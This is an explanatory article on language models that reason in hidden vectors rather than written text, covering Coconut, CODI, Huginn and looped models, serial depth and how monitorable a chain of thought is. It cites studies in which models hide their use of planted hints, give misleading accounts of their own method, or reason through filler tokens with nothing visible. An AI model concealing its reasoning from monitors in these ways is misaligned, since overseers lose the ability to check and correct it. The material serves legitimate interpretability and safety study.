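# Interpretability of AI models that reason in continuous latent space instead of text

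## What changes when a model reasons in vectors instead of words

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal vectors, without writing the steps down as text. Most current reasoning models write out their steps before answering a hard question. This text, called the chain of thought (CoT), is in more or less ordinary language, so people can read it and automated monitors can scan it for signs of misbehaviour. Some newer designs do part or all of this reasoning in vectors. Each vector is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, and people can't tell what the numbers mean by looking at them. Interpretability research tries to work out what they represent.

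Reasoning in vectors is informally called neuralese. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, traces the recent alarm over it to a report in *The Information*, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model with a technique that lets the model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. How worried to be depends on how a language model gets from one word to the next.

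### One forward pass

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all frontier models are transformers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formally describes a forward pass, in which a transformer processes a text once.

The model looks up each token's vector in a table and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Inside each layer, attention compares the vector at each position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted mix of information from those positions. A feed-forward network then computes a further update for each position separately and adds it. A position's hidden state is its vector after a given layer.

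At the top, the output decoder uses the last position's hidden state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The system samples one token, appends it to the text, and starts again from the lookup table. It normally caches what attention needs from earlier positions to avoid recomputing it.

OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the research institute AI2, has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

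### Why writing helps

Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It has to square the legs, use the squares to find the hypotenuse, and then add up the sides. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the model can't do them in parallel, and a fixed number of layers has room for only so many steps in sequence. Writing out a token lets the model take more steps. Once it writes "13", that token becomes input to the first layer, and the model can use all its layers again to work out the perimeter.

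Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero, and they prove how much it expands what a transformer can compute. With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve (the class AC⁰). Such circuits cannot even decide whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can. In the proof, the model writes one token per gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs, the feed-forward network computes the output, and the token records it.

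They also trained small transformers on such tasks, including composing a sequence of permutations of five objects, where every step depends on the running result. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly near 20%, about the same as guessing, but even shallow models learned the task when they used one.

The benefit of writing tokens depends on what they contain and how many there are. In an older experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote a row of dots, as many as the problem needed tokens, did no better than one that answered immediately. Li and colleagues explain this with their theory, since dots carry no intermediate result back to the model's first layer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain growing with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one growing in proportion to the input length adds real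 power on sequential problems. All of these theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute, so they do not establish what a given trained model will manage without writing out its steps. Several also depend on unproven (if widely believed) conjectures in complexity theory.

### How narrow the channel is

Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). The hidden state that produced the token holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits of storage, which is roughly 3,900 times as many. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same calculation for a vector of 2,560 numbers and a token of about 15 bits, and gets a ratio of about 2,700.

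Arguments for latent reasoning often cite such ratios, which overstate its advantage. The figure of 65,536 bits means that the memory could store 2^65,536 distinct patterns. That information is usable only if the layers that receive the vector respond differently to different patterns, and a network that responded to every digit would be far too sensitive to rounding.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a model can recover from one vector. They froze the model, adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen passage from it, and calculated how many bits of uncertainty about the passage the vector removed. For Llama-3.2-1B, the vector removed about 2,120 bits on passages from books, or 6.5% of its nominal 32,768 bits. Because they optimised each vector for its passage,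 the result doesn't show that hidden states during ordinary reasoning hold nearly as much information.

Still, 2,120 bits is as much as 125 tokens could carry at 17 bits each. Real tokens carry less, since 17 bits is also a ceiling and a predictable word conveys almost nothing. So the factor in the thousands is only nominal, and text carries less information than vectors by a factor of perhaps a hundred or more.

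Some of the hidden state that the token doesn't capture remains available to later positions. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that attention gives wide access to the cached states of earlier positions. But they describe these states as "depth-frozen". What layer 20 computes at one position, for example, can feed only layers above 20 at later positions, so it can't go through the whole stack again. The top layer's output doesn't enter the cache at all.

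### Serial depth

Serial depth is the largest number of layer computations a model can perform in a row without passing information through a written token. In an ordinary transformer, it equals the number of layers.

In a 32-layer transformer, information moves up one layer at a time. Attention can carry it to a later position, but this also takes it up a layer, because each layer uses only the outputs of the layers below it. After the last layer, the information can affect further computation only through the output decoder and a sampled token. Lengthening the text from 100 tokens to 100,000 adds starting points and paths through the layers, but no path is longer than 32 layers. A 1,000-token chain of thought can perform about 32,000 layer computations in sequence, but only by passing through a written token after every 32.

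*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with signatories from most of the large AI developers, bases its safety argument on the fact that any sufficiently long serial reasoning has to go through the text, which the model uses as working memory. The paper adds that nothing in the architecture makes this text understandable, and a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. For now this is less likely because models learn to use words from human writing and mostly keep using them that way.

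The number of layers is a slightly loose measure of serial depth. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a normalisation step should count as a layer, and whether an attention layer should count as deeper than a linear one. They instead rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations, each on at most two numbers, and measure the longest path between points that people can interpret. The measure is defined using the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. Nobody can find that circuit for certain, so they compute upper bounds, such as 11,662 for Google's Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length.

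On this finer scale the length of the text does matter a little, since adding up n numbers two at a time takes log₂ n rounds and attention has to sum over the whole text. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

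where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers and 4,096-number vectors this comes to 2,464 for a text of 4,096 tokens and 2,720 for one of about a million. The text is 256 times as long and the depth goes up by a tenth. Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that their measure follows the layer count closely, with a few exceptions, so counting layers will do for most purposes.

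The result assumes an ordinary transformer. Some models include recurrent layers, which pass a state from each position to the next within the same layer, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the depth of these models grows with the length of the text. A low depth figure also doesn't guarantee that people can read the model's reasoning, because Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as text even if training has turned it into gibberish, provided the model originally learned those tokens from human-readable material. They chose this rule so that a developer can work out the depth of a design before training it.

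### Two ways round the limit

Latent reasoning raises serial depth by adding computation that does not end in a token, mainly in one of two places. Continuous-thought models, such as Coconut and CODI, add vector steps along the sequence by feeding the final-layer hidden state back in as the next input instead of sampling a token. Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, such as Huginn, run the same block of layers several times before emitting each token. With a 32-layer stack, ten passes joined by continuous thoughts make a chain of 320 layer computations with nothing written in between, and looping the whole stack four times makes a chain of 128. Papers often distinguish "horizontal" from "vertical" latent reasoning, but they use the labels inconsistently. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) classifies Coconut as horizontal, while Zhu and colleagues classify hidden-state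 feedback as vertical recurrence. A model can also reason in vectors while it writes text normally. The design by Wang and colleagues does this by feeding back the sampled token and the hidden state together.

### Reading a step, checking it, changing it

In the triangle example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one line of the written solution gives the hypotenuse as √169 = 13 cm. A reader can see which quantity the model has reached and check the arithmetic, since 25 + 144 is 169. Developers also use step-by-step checking in training, where it is called process supervision. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which this method worked better in mathematics than scoring only the final answer. An experimenter can also change the 13 to 16, let the model continue, and see whether the perimeter comes out as 33 instead of 30.

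Whether someone can read a reasoning step, whether they can check it, and whether it affects the answer are separate questions, though people tend to group them under "readability". A reader may be able to read a proof step but not check it. A step may also be correct but have no effect on the answer, which only editing the step would reveal.

Reading, checking and changing a model's reasoning each become a research problem when the reasoning is in vectors. Reading it takes a decoder such as the logit lens, which applies the model's own output decoder to an intermediate hidden state to see which tokens it favours. Checking it means assuming that the decoder was right and that the vector held nothing else important. Changing it is harder still, because the experimenter can't type in a new value and instead needs a vector that differs from the original only in, say, the length of a hypotenuse.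 *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which presents a family of looped models, notes that the usual test of written reasoning is to alter the text and look for an effect on the answer, and acknowledges that its authors cannot manipulate their models' latent reasoning in this way. The nearest substitute is activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces a hidden state with one from another run.

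### Faithfulness

Written reasoning is an incomplete record of a model's computation, so latent reasoning should not be compared with it as if it were a full transcript. Even when a model reasons in text, all the computation between two tokens happens in vectors, and the text may omit what mattered or include what did not. Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when the information that decides the answer travels from the prompt through the chain of thought, and unfaithful when some of that information goes directly from the prompt to the answer.

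Barez and colleagues break the idea into four requirements:

- The steps are causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on some unstated motive.
- The trace is complete, in that it discloses every critical cause. It need not report every internal operation.
- The reasoning is sound by the normal standards of logic.

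They are inconsistent about the last of these, saying it is not strictly required but then listing it among the jointly necessary conditions. It seems right not to require it, since a faithful record of bad reasoning should include the mistakes.

The failures they collect from other people's experiments are not exotic. Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer into the prompt and looked at whether models that used it would admit to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Arcuschin and colleagues found models making an error in one line and then quietly using the correct value further down, as if a solution gave the hypotenuse as 16 and went on to add 13. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size working alongside the calculation proper. Asked for its method, the model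 described carrying digits as schoolchildren do. (This last case is weaker evidence about chains of thought, since the model was describing its method on request and not working the sum out on paper.)

Tests with planted hints can, however, overstate how unfaithful models are, as Barez and colleagues partly acknowledge. A hint makes a question easy, and a model that can answer within one forward pass doesn't need to write out its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model with more serial depth can work out more between one token and the next, so fewer questions require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect the share of tasks that need it to shrink as models get better at reasoning in their activations, whatever the architecture.

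*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* correctly argues that in a looped model the sequence of hidden states is itself the causal path to the answer, unlike a written rationalisation. But this does not by itself make latent reasoning more faithful, because faithfulness is a property of an explanation, and a list of 4,096 numbers explains nothing until someone decodes it. The decoded version can be incomplete or play no causal role in the answer, just as a written chain of thought can.

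## Continuous-thought models: hidden states fed back as input

Most research on continuous thoughts starts from Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Coconut is an ordinary transformer that, while reasoning, takes its final-layer hidden state as the next input instead of a token's embedding vector. It can do this because the two vectors have the same length (768 numbers in GPT-2, the small model used in most of the Coconut experiments).

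### From text to vectors and back

After the question, the system inserts a marker that opens latent mode. The model then computes a series of continuous thoughts z₁, z₂ and so on:

z₁ = F(e(x₁), …, e(xₙ))

zₖ₊₁ = F(e(x₁), …, e(xₙ), z₁, …, zₖ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the question, including the opening marker, and e maps a token to its vector. F runs the whole transformer and returns the final-layer hidden state at the last position, after the final normalisation, which keeps the numbers from growing too large. Earlier thoughts stay in the sequence, so later positions can attend to all of them.

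A closing marker returns the model to ordinary text. Hao and colleagues tried both training a small classifier to decide when to stop and always running the same number of thoughts. The two methods worked about equally well, so the researchers mostly used a fixed number.

Six continuous thoughts take seven passes through the model. The pass over the question produces z₁, the next five produce z₂ to z₆, and the last takes z₆ as input and begins the answer. With GPT-2's 12 layers, the serial depth is 7 × 12 = 84 layer computations, compared with 12 when GPT-2 answers directly. Written solutions to arithmetic problems in these experiments averaged 25 tokens, or about 300 layer computations, with a token written after every 12. So Coconut does less computation in sequence than a model that writes out its steps, but its longest run of layer computations without writing a token is seven times as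 long.

### Replacing written steps stage by stage

Training data can't include the right continuous thought for a problem, because nobody knows in advance what it is. Hao and colleagues instead start from written solutions and gradually remove the steps. In one of their example problems, John's grass grows half an inch a month. He cuts it to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4, each cut costs $100, and the problem asks how much he pays per year. The written solution is four equations: 4 − 2 = 2, 2/0.5 = 4, 12/4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300.

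The model first learns to write all four equations. In stage 1, two continuous thoughts replace the first equation, and the model writes the other three. Stage 2 uses four thoughts for the first two equations, and stage 3 uses six for the first three. A final stage keeps the six thoughts and removes the remaining written reasoning, so the model goes straight from the thoughts to the answer, 300. For logic problems, which need at most six steps, the researchers used one thought per step and six stages.

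The training loss counts only the text that comes after the thoughts. A thought therefore just has to help the model predict that text, and doesn't have to encode the equation it replaced. This complicates decoding the thoughts, because the model may not work out the 4 at the position where "2/0.5 = 4" used to stand.

### Where Coconut wins and loses

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on three benchmarks. GSM8K consists of primary-school maths problems, and ProntoQA asks true-or-false questions about chains of invented categories ("every lorpus is floral"). They built the third, ProsQA, themselves. Each ProsQA question gives a set of similar statements and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The statements form a graph with an average of 23 nodes and many dead ends, and the model has to find a route through it.

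The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Each continuous thought counts as one token.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Direct answer | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |
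| Curriculum with no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |

Coconut scores almost 9 points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, but takes about a third of the time (0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26). On ProsQA it scores almost 20 points higher.

The last two rows weaken the ProsQA result. In these versions, the researchers removed written steps on the same schedule but replaced them with either nothing or a fixed "pause" token. With pause tokens the model scores 96.6%, about the same as Coconut, so most of the gain on ProsQA comes from the curriculum. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic benchmarks. But on GSM8K, continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by 10 points, which is better evidence that the vectors help the model solve problems.

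### CODI: one model as teacher and student

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) attribute Coconut's shortfall on GSM8K to its curriculum. They argue that if the model forgets or only partly learns something at one stage, the error carries over into later stages. CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation) trains in a single stage. Like Coconut, it feeds hidden states back as input, but it first passes each one through a small two-layer network.

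During training the same model does two tasks. As the teacher, it reads the question and learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it reads the question, computes six continuous thoughts and gives the answer. The training loss has three terms:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

L_teacher is the usual next-token loss on the written reasoning and answer, L_student is the same loss on the student's answer alone, and α, β and γ are weights. L_KD links the two tasks at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", where the model is about to produce the answer:

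L_KD = (1/M) Σₗ | sg[hₗ(teacher)] − hₗ(student) |

The sum runs over all M layers, and hₗ is the hidden state at the colon after layer l. The stop-gradient operation, sg, means that this term pulls the student towards the teacher and never the other way round. Shen and colleagues chose the colon because, by their analysis, written reasoning acts on its hidden state roughly like an added shift, which the student can learn to reproduce. (Their derivation leaves out the softmax in attention, so it is only an approximation.)

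On GSM8K, GPT-2 trained this way scored 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning and 34.1% for Coconut. The 28.2% gain over the previous best reported in the abstract is relative, equal to 9.6 points. The gap to written reasoning was wider with the larger Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 55.6% against 61.6%. Removing L_KD lowered GPT-2's accuracy to 24.5%. Leaving the last reasoning step in the teacher's text lowered it to 31.7%, probably because the teacher could then copy its answer from that step instead of building up a useful hidden state.

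*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that CODI reaches 94% of the accuracy of written reasoning at twice the speed.

In most of these tests, the written reasoning consists only of equations, because Shen and colleagues, like Hao and colleagues, trained on a version of GSM8K that omits the sentences between them. CODI also worked on the full-sentence version, where GPT-2 scored 35.3% with continuous thoughts and 34.8% with text. But even the full-sentence solutions averaged only 62 tokens, while current reasoning models write thousands.

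CODI gives the continuous thoughts themselves no targets, though many of them turn out to decode to intermediate results.

### Can one vector hold several paths?

Hao and colleagues also made the bolder claim that one continuous thought can hold several candidate next steps at once. A vector could in principle keep several branches of a problem open, while a written step commits the model to one. This would let the model search breadth-first, exploring all the options one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on.

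As evidence, they stopped Coconut after one or two thoughts on ProsQA, made it continue in text, and measured the probability it gave each category it might name next. In one example, the model had to choose among four categories that Alex belongs to. After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, at 0.33. After two, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a branch that had not been leading. Across the test set, the probabilities were well spread after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. The model was also better at telling good branches from bad ones near the end of a path, which would explain why delaying a decision helps.

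This is suggestive, but an ordinary language model also spreads its probabilities over several words when it is unsure, and that isn't considered a search. To show a search, the experiment would have to find that the vector carries the alternatives forward and that later steps use them. In addition, a model with no continuous thoughts did almost as well on ProsQA.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that such a search is at least possible. They consider graph reachability, the problem of deciding which of two target nodes can be reached from a starting node by following arrows, and construct a two-layer transformer that solves it. After c steps, its continuous thought is

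z_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, |V_c| is their number, and u_v is the vector for node v. So the thought is an equal mixture of every node reached so far. One step of the search works as follows:

1. The first layer copies the two ends of each arrow onto the token that marks the arrow in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the thought attends to every arrow that starts at a node in the mixture, and adds the node at the other end.
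3. The feed-forward network removes nodes with very small weights, which are noise, and makes the remaining weights equal.

At the end, the model compares the mixture with the two targets and picks the one it contains.

The number of steps needed is the diameter of the graph, the greatest distance between any two nodes. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes its steps as text needs on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes. Nobody has proved that this many are necessary, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open. Their construction also gives every token in the vocabulary a direction perpendicular to all the others, which requires each vector to have at least as many numbers as there are tokens. In a real model with 100,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per vector, the directions can't all be perpendicular.

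They then trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on a version of ProsQA with one token per node. It answered nearly every question correctly, while a two-layer model that wrote out its steps scored about 75% and a 12-layer one 83%. The models that wrote out their steps were at a disadvantage because their training text showed only the finished route, never a search with dead ends. Attention inside the Coconut model behaved roughly as the theory predicts. At the first step, arrows from reachable nodes received an average attention score of 2.12, and the rest 0.04. By the fourth step, attention was more concentrated on the correct route, whose arrows averaged 2.23, compared with 0.61 for arrows at the edge of the search as a whole. Trained models thus seem to favour promising branches, and the equal mixture in the formula is an idealisation.

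*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a reason why training would produce this behaviour without explicitly targeting it. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the quantity that controls how strongly a thought attends to matching arrows stays bounded during training, so the model never favours one option strongly enough to discard the others. All this evidence comes from small graph problems, and it is contested. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) finds that removing the continuous thoughts from trained Coconut models changes their predictions by at most 1.0%.

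### Mixtures of token vectors

Soft thinking falls between text and continuous thoughts. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual, but instead of sampling one token, it feeds back the average of the token vectors weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives 60% to "13" and 40% to "12", the next input is 0.6 e("13") + 0.4 e("12"), where e is a token's vector. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes the original version, by Zhang and colleagues, as a way to preserve the alternatives in the next-token distribution.

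An overseer can log the probabilities and see exactly which tokens went into the mixture, which is impossible with a raw hidden state. A mixture of two tokens at 60% and 40% is easy to interpret, but a long series of mixtures of twenty tokens each would be hard to follow.

### How large these models have become

As of late 2026, the largest published continuous-thought models had about 8 billion parameters, and most were much smaller. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) say in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that most demonstrations target small models. Their own experiments use models with up to 8 billion parameters.

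Results for Coconut on 8B models are inconsistent. When Hao and colleagues applied it to Llama 3-8B, it scored 43.6% on GSM8K, barely above the 42.2% for direct answers. They suggest that larger models are harder to switch to vectors because they have had so much training on language. But in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Coconut on Qwen3-8B and got 76.1%, against 28.4% for direct answers. The two models are about the same size, so size alone can't explain the poor result with Llama. The base model and training data also differed.

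Written reasoning still did better on Qwen3-8B, particularly on harder problems. It scored 88.6% on GSM8K and 80.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Coconut scored 46.6% on MATH-500 and CODI scored 48.3%. The written solutions to MATH-500 averaged about 2,000 tokens, and about six vectors apparently can't replace all of that text. Yang and colleagues' method, SWITCH, lets the model move in and out of latent mode while it writes. It scored 79.3% on MATH-500, nearly matching written reasoning, but its solutions still contained about 1,700 tokens of text, only 17% fewer.

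### What has held them back

Training gets much slower because the model can't compute a continuous thought until it has computed the one before it. When a model trains on text, all the tokens already exist, so it can train on every position in a single parallel pass. Coconut instead needs n + 1 sequential passes for n thoughts, which is manageable for six. If a model fed back its hidden state at every token of a 10,000-token solution, exact training would take 10,000 sequential passes.

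Researchers now approximate the feedback during training to avoid computing it one token at a time. In *The Temporal Residual* (2026), Cai, Zhu and Arora run several parallel passes over the whole text, and each position in a new pass receives the state that its left-hand neighbour had in the previous pass. Every pass carries information one token further. With six passes, training takes 2.9 times as much compute per token as usual. With too few passes, a model can have a good training loss but perform poorly in use. A version trained with two passes had the best loss when measured with two, but in actual use, where the feedback runs exactly, it was no more accurate than a model without feedback. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) instead computes the fed-back states during training from written reasoning, which is available in advance. This makes training fully parallel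 again but requires suitable text for every step.

These methods are limited by their dependence on written solutions. Without its curriculum, Coconut did no better than answering directly, and CODI needs its teacher. Methods that pair each thought with a step, such as Coconut, also need solutions with clearly separated steps. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that the MATH dataset's free-form solutions lack such steps.

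Adding more continuous thoughts doesn't reliably help. Coconut became unstable with three thoughts per step, and CODI's accuracy peaked at six thoughts in total. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that the thought vectors in both designs tend to become nearly identical as their number grows. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that running all the planned steps can leave a model less accurate than stopping early. Models typically use around ten thoughts, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026).

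Reinforcement learning, which developers rely on to train current reasoning models, is also awkward. It works by making the tokens of successful attempts more probable, but a continuous thought has no probability, since the model computes it without sampling anything. Yang and colleagues get round this by applying reinforcement learning only to the written tokens, including the markers that open and close latent mode, while letting the vectors run exactly as they would in use. (Soft thinking is easier to train because a system can sample its mixtures at random.)

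### Feedback alongside ordinary text

Some newer designs keep the chain of thought and feed hidden states back while the model writes. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters this way, and average accuracy on 17 benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. When they fed back the state from just one layer, a layer somewhat below the top worked better than the final one, possibly because the final state is specialised for choosing the next token. If later models also feed back states from below the final layer, those states may be harder to decode, because the model's output decoder is made for final-layer states.

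Cai and colleagues added feedback to an existing model with 4.2 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each token passes a second vector to the next token, and every layer can read it and write to it. On three mathematics competitions, the model's accuracy was 5 to 13 points higher than that of a model trained on the same data without feedback, and its solutions were 9 to 16% shorter.

Such a model still writes a full chain of thought, but long reasoning no longer has to go through that text. Over 1,000 tokens, information can pass through up to 32,000 layer computations without becoming a token, though the usable depth is smaller in practice because the top third of the layers hardly writes to the second vector. To test whether the model could reason outside the text, Cai and colleagues trained it with part of each written solution replaced by meaningless filler tokens. It then solved 21% of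 GSM8K problems when it answered immediately and 40% after a thousand filler tokens, with no reasoning visible in the text. The gain disappeared when they set the second vector to zero, and a standard model with the same training gained nothing from the filler.

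## Recurrent-depth models: the same layers run several times per token

Recurrent-depth models, which loop a block of layers before writing each token, are much easier to train than continuous-thought models. Each loop needs only what the same loop computed at earlier positions, so a looped model can train on every position of a text in parallel. It also learns from ordinary text, without worked solutions. This probably explains why looped models have been trained on trillions of tokens, while most continuous-thought models are small adaptations of existing ones.

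### How Huginn works

The best-documented example is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues present in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has two opening layers that embed the input, a core block of four layers that updates a state, and two closing layers that decode the final state:

e = P(x)

s₀ ~ N(0, σ²I)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

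p = C(s_r)

Here x is the text so far, and P, R and C are the opening, core and closing layers. The state s holds 5,280 numbers for each position, r is the number of loops, and p gives the next-token probabilities. In each loop, the core block concatenates e and the previous state, uses a learned matrix to shrink the result back to 5,280 numbers, and passes it through the block's four layers.

Geiping and colleagues compare giving the model e at every step to gradient descent, which improves a guess gradually and uses the data at each step. If the model received e only at the start, the input could influence the result only through the starting state. The starting state s₀ is random noise, which pushes the model to learn an update that leads to the same state from any starting point. Earlier work had found that this makes loops more stable.

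With 32 loops, the serial depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations, though the model stores only eight layers. Doubling the loops to 64 raises the depth to 260 without adding parameters.

During training, the number of loops varies at random:

τ ~ N(log 32 − σ²/2, σ)

r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

With σ = 1/2 (not the σ of the starting noise), most draws fall below 32 and a few are far above it. To save memory, training backpropagates through only the last eight loops.

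The first two attempts at full-scale training failed. In one, the hidden states became nearly identical for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so its predictions were equally good after 1 loop and after 32. Different normalisation and a lower learning rate fixed this. The second failure shows that serial depth is only an upper limit on how much useful serial computation a model does, since extra loops may not improve its predictions.

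### More loops, better answers

The table shows Huginn's accuracy, in per cent, as the number of loops rises. ARC tests school science, HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU tests academic knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on each.

| Loops | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
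| 4 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 45.1 | 24.9 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 48.7 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The model makes most of its gain on ARC-Easy in the first eight loops, while on ARC-Challenge it keeps improving with more. Geiping and colleagues say that HellaSwag performance nearly peaks at eight loops, which doesn't fit their own figures. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0% with one loop to 34.8% with 32. The model also wrote out its steps in that test, so the loops helped it reason in text rather than replacing the text.

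The useful number of loops also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, after about 20 when it included one solved example, and after about 32 when it included 25 to 50 examples.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same eight layers without looping. After 180 billion tokens, this version scored 1.8% on GSM8K, and the looped version scored 9.0%. The looped version did far more computation per token, so the comparison doesn't show whether loops are better than extra layers. The paper's claim that Huginn reaches a computational load "equivalent to 50 billion parameters" also describes the amount of computation, not the quality of the answers. Huginn performed about as well as the first OLMo-7B and much worse than OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on five times as many tokens.

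Huginn can also stop looping early. After each loop, it compares the next-token probabilities with those from the previous loop and stops if their KL divergence, a measure of how much they differ, is below 0.0005. Stopping early hardly changed scores on a conversation benchmark. Questions on moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics, so the loop count isn't a simple measure of how hard people would find a question. An overseer can still log the count without decoding anything.

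### Convergence, orbits and drift

Geiping and colleagues tracked how the state at each token changed from loop to loop. They measured its distance from the state after 128 loops and plotted its path along the directions in which the states varied most. For many tokens, the state settled at a fixed point. It settled more slowly at important words. When a user asked for help making a bomb and said that someone at school had wronged them, the state at "wronged" settled especially slowly.

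Some states never settled. In one test question, Claire makes a 3-egg omelette every morning, and the model must work out how many dozen eggs she eats in four weeks. The state at the token "3" moved in repeating cycles, which the researchers call orbits. Ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic sometimes represent numbers with similar periodic patterns, so the orbits may be related to calculation, but they also appeared on words such as "makes" and "thinks". Other states drifted steadily in one direction, and the researchers suggest that the model could use this drift to count how many times the layers have run.

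When the researchers restarted the model from different random states, the same orbits, fixed points and drifts came back, so the patterns are unlikely to be accidents of the starting noise. But the evidence is a handful of selected tokens, and the researchers didn't disturb an orbit to see whether the answer changed. The patterns also describe how a state moves, not what it represents. It would take a decoder to tell whether the state orbiting at the "3" means the model has worked out that Claire eats 84 eggs, or that 84 eggs make 7 dozen.

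### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

Looping is almost as old as the transformer. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the usual stack of different layers with one block that repeatedly revises the vectors at all positions. It added adaptive computation time (Graves, 2016), which let each position stop after a different number of steps. On bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with questions about short stories, the model's average error was 0.21%, compared with 15.2% for a standard transformer, with a separate model trained on 10,000 examples for each task. The model took an average of 2.3 steps per position for questions that depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts, and 3.8 for three.

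Later versions often dropped the adaptive stopping, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026). Some researchers shared weights between layers mainly to make models smaller, and lost interest as larger models became practical. The idea returned in 2025 as a way for models to reason. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) trains a router that chooses a loop depth for each token. In one comparison, the model averaged 39.5% on six benchmarks with a learned router and 38.7% with random depths.

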